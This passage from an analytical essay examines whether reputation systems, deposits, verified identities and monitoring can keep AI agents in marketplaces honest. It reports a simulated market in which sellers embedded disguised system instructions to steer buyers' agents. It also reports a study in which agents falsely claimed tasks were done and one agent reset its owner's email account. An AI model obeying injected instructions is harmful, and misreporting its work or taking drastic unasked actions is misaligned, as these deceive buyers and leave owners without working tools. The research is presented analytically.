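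Validation could supply one, since a validator checks the work itself. But Xiong and colleagues found no working Validation Registry on the three blockchains. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that a buyer's agent that turns a public score directly into a decision to pay may put any amount at risk. It proposes limiting payments by how much trust honest agents have extended to one another. If honest agents are together willing to risk $50 on a group of colluders, the group can't raise that limit by adding a thousand false identities.

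### Votes that agents rarely cast

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has a simpler system. Agents vote posts and comments up or down, and each agent accumulates a score called karma. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days.

Agents on Moltbook almost never downvoted. Downvotes made up 0.6% of votes on posts, compared with a typical 10–20% on Reddit, the human site that Moltbook imitates. The 6.7 million comments received 1,084 downvotes in total, and 97% of comments received no upvotes. A false statement was therefore very unlikely to lower its author's score.

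An earlier study, summarised in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), found that the top 10% of posts received 96.6% of the upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that votes don't reflect quality, because upvotes had almost no correlation with a post's length or with whether it contained a link. This argument is weak, because length and links are poor measures of quality. Their evidence about karma is stronger. The agent with the highest karma had 235,000 points but only four posts, and no post on the site received more than 7,858 upvotes. They conclude that karma on this scale came from somewhere other than participation.

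The agents' instructions help explain why they voted so little. Every 30 minutes, a typical agent fetched a checklist from Moltbook and followed it. The checklist included commenting but didn't at first include voting, although other guidance told agents to upvote good posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored such guidance until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Ye and Steinhardt's agents likewise seldom reported anyone until their instructions told them to consider it. A marketplace could require agents to leave a rating after each purchase, but those ratings might not be careful. Much of the feedback in the ERC-8004 registries also seems to have come from programs following a routine.

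Moltbook is a poor test of what happens when reputation matters, because agents earned nothing by taking part and lost nothing when their karma fell. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes participation as optional and separate from the agents' actual jobs. Researchers also can't be sure that agents alone decided how to vote. Humans are supposed to watch without voting, but *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cautions that data from such a new platform may not be valid. None of these studies checked whether posts were true.

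### Fake credentials in a trial marketplace

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market for testing agents before they trade with real money. In the paper *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) filled it with agents representing invented restaurants and building contractors, and other agents representing customers. The customers' agents searched for businesses, asked questions, received offers and paid.

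In some runs, businesses put false claims in their descriptions. One restaurant advertised a Michelin listing, another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and a third accused nearby competitors of causing food poisoning. Other descriptions contained text disguised as system instructions that told customers' agents to choose the business.

The tactics had almost no effect on customers' agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them. Agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were vulnerable to several of the tactics. Those on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B paid more to businesses with fake credentials or invented praise. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

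Bansal and colleagues tested only false credentials, so we can't tell from their results whether the models that resisted them could distinguish false credentials from real ones. An agent that ignores every credential can't be fooled by a fake one, but it also gives no advantage to a restaurant with a real Michelin listing. Cheap-talk theory predicts this outcome.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60–100% of the time depending on the model and the market. The third offer usually had almost no chance. A good reputation can't help a seller much if its offer arrives after the buyer has already paid someone else.

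The simulation had no ratings and no repeated dealings, so it didn't test whether reputation would have discouraged the false claims. Researchers could run such a test by adding reviews and refunds, which the software allows.

### Agents that reported unfinished work as done

Researchers wrote the lies that businesses told in the simulated market, but *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports false statements that nobody had scripted. In February 2026, the team gave agents their own email accounts, persistent memory, chat server access and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make them fail. Some agents ran on Claude Opus and others on Kimi K2.5, an open model from China.

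In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer system showed otherwise. Some agents said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. Under pressure from the researcher, it suggested resetting the whole email account, asked for confirmation, and then announced that the reset was complete. It had disabled its own email program, which left its owner with an agent that couldn't use email, and it hadn't properly checked whether the secret was gone.

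It is hard to say whether Ash lied. It had reason to believe that it had reset something, but not that the email no longer existed. Shapira and colleagues stress that when they write that an agent "believed" something, they are describing only its behaviour and statements. An agent that says "done" without checking may mislead its customer without intending to.

Such statements are a particular problem for ratings because customers often rate a job based on the agent's own account of it, whereas a postcard buyer can look at the postcards before rating the dealer. If a seller's agent falsely says that it has tested a component, and the component seems to work, the buyer may leave five stars. The false message then improves the seller's reputation instead of damaging it.

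The study doesn't show how common false completion reports are, because Shapira and colleagues set out only to prove that such failures occur, and the participants were trying to cause them. The agents also had more freedom than the software's security guidelines recommend. No rating system was in place, so we can't tell from these cases whether one would have made the agents more careful.

### Finding the lies that ratings miss

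A marketplace could measure false claims by auditing a random sample, whether or not anyone has complained. Suppose it secretly checks 200 components that sellers describe as tested and finds that 16 of them never were. That suggests about 8% of all such claims are false, give or take 4 percentage points. Checking only the components that buyers complained about would miss every false claim that buyers hadn't noticed. The marketplace would also need the sellers' logs to separate lies from errors.

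If every seller on a platform has a rating, an audit alone can't measure how much of their honesty is due to the ratings, because there are no unrated sellers to compare them with. The marketplace could measure this by hiding the ratings in a random half of its product categories, telling the sellers, and auditing both halves. If 8% of claims were false with ratings and 14% without, the ratings would have prevented about 6 false claims for every 100 claims made.

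None of the field studies of eBay, Amazon, ERC-8004 or Moltbook described here made this comparison. The postcard experiment came closest, because it varied a seller's reputation and kept everything else the same. But it measured how much buyers trusted the seller, and his honesty never varied.

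## Whether an AI agent can carry a reputation

An AI agent can keep the same name while its operator changes the model, instructions and memory behind it, unlike the postcard dealer, who was the same man under every name he used. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation therefore can't govern agents built on language models. If this is right, better ratings and honest juries won't help, because even an accurate record would be tied only to the agent's name.

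### The argument and how far it holds

Hu and colleagues draw on earlier research to list eight conditions for reputation, including a lasting identity, memory and sensitivity to sanctions. They think people meet these conditions because each person has a body that persists, suffers and can't be copied. They make five claims to argue that AI agents can't carry a reputation.

1. Reputation works only if past conduct under a name predicts future conduct under it, and if the fear of losing the name's standing changes what its holder does.
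2. An agent is an assembly of parts (model, instructions, tools and memory), and its operator can replace any of them without changing the name.
3. An agent's character comes largely from its instructions and can drift during a long conversation.
4. The model doesn't change with experience, and others can wipe or edit the agent's memory, so a penalty teaches it nothing lasting.
5. An operator can copy or discard an agent at almost no cost, so losing a name doesn't hurt.

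Hu and colleagues conclude that a good reputation score gives buyers false confidence and reduces pressure on the agents' operators, whom regulators could hold accountable. Their argument is conceptual and relies on other researchers' experiments for its facts. Each of their claims about agents is true of at least some agents, but some of the traits they describe weaken reputation less than they suggest.

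#### A new model or new instructions

A change of model or instructions can turn an honest seller into a liar, as the differences among Tang and colleagues' sellers suggest. The operator often doesn't choose the change, because the company that supplies the model updates it without notice.

Suppose a seller's record shows that 98% of its answers were true, and there is a 10% chance that it now runs on a model that tells the truth only 60% of the time. A buyer should expect a true answer about 94% of the time (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60%). Occasional model changes therefore make a record weaker evidence, but not worthless. The danger is greater if the operator times the change for its largest order, though the enemy in Sobel's theory exploits a good record in the same way by changing only its behaviour.

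*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view from Hu and colleagues, defining an agent by its lasting identity, memory and code and treating the model as a replaceable part. This definition could settle which agent a record belongs to, but it doesn't make a new model behave like the old one.

An attacker can also change an agent's instructions by hiding new ones in a message or document that the agent reads. A good reputation then helps the attacker, since buyers trust what the hijacked agent tells them.

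#### A wiped memory

Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's working text that the agent has been punished for misconduct. The agent may produce an apology and a promise to reform, but both disappear when the text does.

That is a good argument against expecting punishment to reform an agent. Deterrence, however, requires only that the agent know about the penalty and have instructions that make it matter. A marketplace could show the agent its current standing before every sale. In the earlier experiments, some agents responded to incentives while others ignored sanctions, so sanctions can deter some agents but not others, and the operator decides which kind to use.

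#### Copies running at once

Many copies of an agent may serve different buyers at once under one name. If the copies are identical, this helps buyers, because each copy's conduct is evidence about the rest. But the copies can also all lie before the first complaint arrives. In the earlier example of the honesty condition, exclusion was certain and took away future business worth 19, enough to deter a lie that earned 10. If the operator adds copies for one burst of sales and five of them lie, the operator gains 50, but the market can exclude the name only once. A marketplace could prevent this by limiting how many unsettled sales each name may have.

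Hu and colleagues also warn that someone could clone a trusted agent and run the clone under another name. This seems less serious, since a buyer who looks up the new name will find no record. The clone benefits only if buyers judge agents by how they write.

The claim that an operator can cheaply discard a name does the most damage, and it applied to people online long before language models.

### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

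Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a large group whose members meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the full record of every name. If names are permanent, members can cooperate all the time apart from accidental slips, because they cheat anyone who has cheated. If new names are free, a cheater can return under a new name and look like a newcomer.

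The group can still deter cheating by making newcomers "pay their dues". Established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it to become established themselves. If 10% of members leave and are replaced each period, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better. In a large group, distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated would spare them little, because somebody cheats by mistake in almost every period.

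This result concerns cooperation, and it assumes accurate records. In a market that depends on messages, dues might mean that buyers test a new seller's components before paying, or pay the seller less. Dues for AI agents should probably be set in money or calendar time rather than completed sales, because an agent could complete many tiny sales within hours, perhaps to its operator's other agents.

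### What a new name has to cost

Suppose a new name costs F, including any dues. A seller that the market excludes can pay F and start again, so exclusion costs it at most F. If a lie earns g and leads to exclusion with probability p, and the market never excludes honest sellers, lying stops paying only when

g ≤ pF, or F ≥ g/p.

If each lie gains a seller 10 and carries a 75% chance of exclusion, the cost of a name, F, must be at least 10/0.75, or about 13.3. A seller that lies until it is caught tells 1.33 lies per name on average and earns 13.3 from them, so it makes a profit if a name costs any less.

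If the market also wrongly excludes honest sellers 2% of the time, F must be at least 10/(0.75 − 0.02), or 13.7. Honest sellers then spend about 0.27 of the 1 they earn each period on replacement names. A price this high also keeps some honest sellers out. If a seller earns 1 a period and values each period at 0.9 times the one before, its future business is worth 10, so it won't pay even 13.3 to enter.

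A liar may also be able to buy a name with good ratings, since registries such as ERC-8004 let owners transfer an agent's entry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that an agent can't transfer, but an operator could still sell its whole business.

#### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

F may also have to rise as a seller succeeds. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation brings it more business, which increases both its future fees and the amount it could steal. The model is about theft rather than false messages, but the chance to win a large order by lying is a similar temptation.

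In the simplest case, reputation changes very slowly. Suppose an agent can either steal 70% of the money it handles or earn a 6% fee on it every period. If each period counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, the fees are worth 0.06/0.05, or 120% of one period's business. Honesty is then worth more than theft, and the gap widens as the business grows. If each period counts only 0.9 times as much as the one before, the fees are worth 60%, so each improvement in reputation makes theft more attractive by bringing in more business.

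### One party posing as many

When new names are easy to create, one operator can also pose as many agents. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) studied this problem in computer networks that rely on many independent members. He proved that without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as several, except under unrealistic assumptions.

To stop one operator from posing as many members, a network might ask every member to solve a hard puzzle at the same moment, on the theory that one computer can't solve many at once. But an operator with 1,000 times the computing power of the least powerful member can still pass as 1,000 members. If the tests happen at different times, it can pass as any number by reusing the same computers. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't prevent this either. If a newcomer needs only five members to vouch for it, an operator that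 gets five agents accepted can then admit as many more as it likes.

Hu and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Cheng and Friedman showing that no useful reputation score can both treat all names alike and resist an attacker who creates many fake names. Buyers can avoid the problem by giving more weight to reviewers they already trust, but newcomers' reports then count for little.

### Making somebody else bear the loss

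#### The operator

The simplest reply to Hu and colleagues is to attach the reputation to the operator. A seller's record then survives a change of model, and the operator, who chose the model and wrote the instructions, loses the business. Hu and colleagues partly concede this when they explain that companies can have reputations, despite lacking bodies, because shareholders, executives and employees suffer when the company's reputation is damaged. An agent with an identifiable operator also has people behind it.

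They answer that this works for today's services but will fail as agents hire other agents, and fail completely when no person controls an agent. Tracing responsibility is already difficult. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, finds no deployed way to verify a chain of delegation through several agents. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a registry that ties every agent to a legal person.

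Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that finding the human behind an agent is not enough, because the operator may be bankrupt or abroad, or may have taken reasonable care and still been unable to predict what the agent would do. They propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and lose money in lawsuits. They predict that the systems running it would obey the law to protect its assets, and would share control only with systems that have the same goals.

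This would make it possible to collect a penalty, but only up to the value of the company's assets. If an A-corp holds assets worth 5 and its owners aren't liable for more, it has the same incentive to lie as a seller who can buy a new name for 5.

Operators would also lose privacy. A-corps would have to disclose their human owners, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) says changes in ownership would go on the public record. Whoever keeps the registry could shut an operator out of the market.

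#### A deposit

A marketplace can instead require a deposit, which must also be at least 13.3 in the example if new names are otherwise free. Unlike an entry fee, the deposit goes back to an honest seller that leaves, and the seller doesn't have to reveal who it is. But the money is tied up until then. If it could earn 1% a period elsewhere, the seller gives up about 0.13 a period.

A deposit that grows with a seller's business can also remove the temptation to steal in Gatta and colleagues' model. In the example with a weight of 0.9, suppose the agent must deposit 20% of the money it handles, and locking up that money costs 1% of the deposit per period. Stealing now yields 50% of a period's business and honest trading yields 58%, so honest trading is more profitable again. But if locking up the money costs too much, a larger deposit can make an honest business less worth keeping.

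Friedman and Resnick note that a deposit needs a central authority to decide when a member has misbehaved, but an entry fee doesn't. They also show that a single fee works badly when members differ, because it keeps out poor members and doesn't deter rich ones. Deposits have a similar problem. A small seller may be unable to afford a deposit of 13.3, while a seller that could earn 50 from one lie would need to deposit about 67.

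Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but object that this is economic regulation rather than reputation. They are right about the label, but all that matters to a buyer is that lying is unprofitable.

#### A verified identity

Friedman and Resnick also propose giving each person one permanent name per marketplace without revealing who they are. An intermediary checks the person's real identity and then certifies a name it can't see. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope that contains carbon paper, so the signature passes through to the letter inside. Software can do this with encryption.

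A liar then can't come back under an equally trusted name, so it again loses all its future business in that market if it is excluded. But a seller that the market excludes by mistake can't start again either. The intermediary can also refuse people, and anyone without accepted documents is left out. An operator might still get around the restriction by paying other people to register for it or, if companies can register, by setting up new ones.

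Verifying who operates an agent doesn't show which model it runs on. *AI Identity* explains that even a model card, the developer's published description of a model, doesn't prove that an agent runs on that model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes identifying agents partly by fingerprints of their algorithms and behaviour, so that operators can't secretly clone them or swap their models.

Someone then has to decide which changes turn an agent into a new one. If every update wipes the record and a seller updates once every 20 periods, an honest seller loses its standing in 5% of periods. If losing its standing hurts the seller as much as exclusion, the honesty condition in the earlier example fails, because even certain exclusion doesn't deter a lie that earns 10. Keeping the record after small updates avoids this, but changing one sentence in a seller's instructions can be enough to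 make it dishonest.

#### Removal without deterrence

Removing a dishonest agent can protect later buyers even if the threat of removal doesn't deter dishonesty. Hu and colleagues call removal futile for language-model agents, however, because an operator can start an identical copy in seconds. Ye and Steinhardt's experiments don't rebut this objection, because the agents they removed couldn't return.

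Removal still limits the lies told under each name to 1.33 on average in the example. If newcomers can take only small orders, on which a lie earns 1, the required price of a name also falls from 13.3 to 1.3. The marketplace then has to raise the order limit slowly, or liars will wait for it to rise. Honest newcomers lose large orders in the meantime. The marketplace also needs the power to expel sellers, which is dangerous if it judges badly or favours some of them.

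### Rules enforced before an action takes effect

Hu and colleagues would replace reputation with controls that act in advance. They propose cryptographically tying an agent's name to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change triggers a new evaluation. Software would continuously compare the agent's actions with what its operator declared it would do, and would restrict or shut down an agent that deviated. They describe this as a direction for research and leave several problems open, including how small a change should require a new evaluation.

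The proposal still gives reputation a role, because a change to the agent would also reset its reputation. But blocking an action has advantages over punishing it afterwards. A rule that stops a seller from withdrawing a buyer's money before delivery works even if the seller has no reputation to protect. It works on an agent's first day and its last, and on copies and agents that ignore penalties.

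Such a rule works because the software has all the information it needs, such as the amount, the account and whether delivery has happened. But software can't determine whether a claim is true from the wording alone, because "This component has passed our tests" may be true from one seller and false from another. Access to the seller's test log would help, if the log is genuine.

A true statement can still mislead. A seller that ran one trivial test can truthfully say that its component "passed every test we ran". Whether this misleads the buyer depends on what the buyer already knows and will conclude, which neither the message nor the log shows. A promise to finish testing by Friday is even harder to judge, because its honesty depends on what the seller intends.

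A language model could estimate which messages are misleading, but it would make mistakes. Ye and Steinhardt's automated judge, which checked for violations such as invented product claims, agreed with a more expensive judge on 81–89% of agents. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are misleading, and a filter blocks 80% of them and 5% of the honest ones. It would block 40 misleading messages and about 48 honest ones, and let 10 misleading ones through.

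Such a filter would also have to read everything agents send. In response to worries about surveillance, Hu and colleagues argue that agents have no relevant privacy interests, and that monitoring would check declared behaviour rather than the content of people's dealings. But software can't determine whether a message is misleading without reading it, and the message may include business secrets of the operator or its customers.

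Rerunning public tests would avoid some of this. For promises and vaguer claims, a marketplace would usually have to wait for the outcome, and then it would need a deposit or an operator's reputation to penalize a lie.
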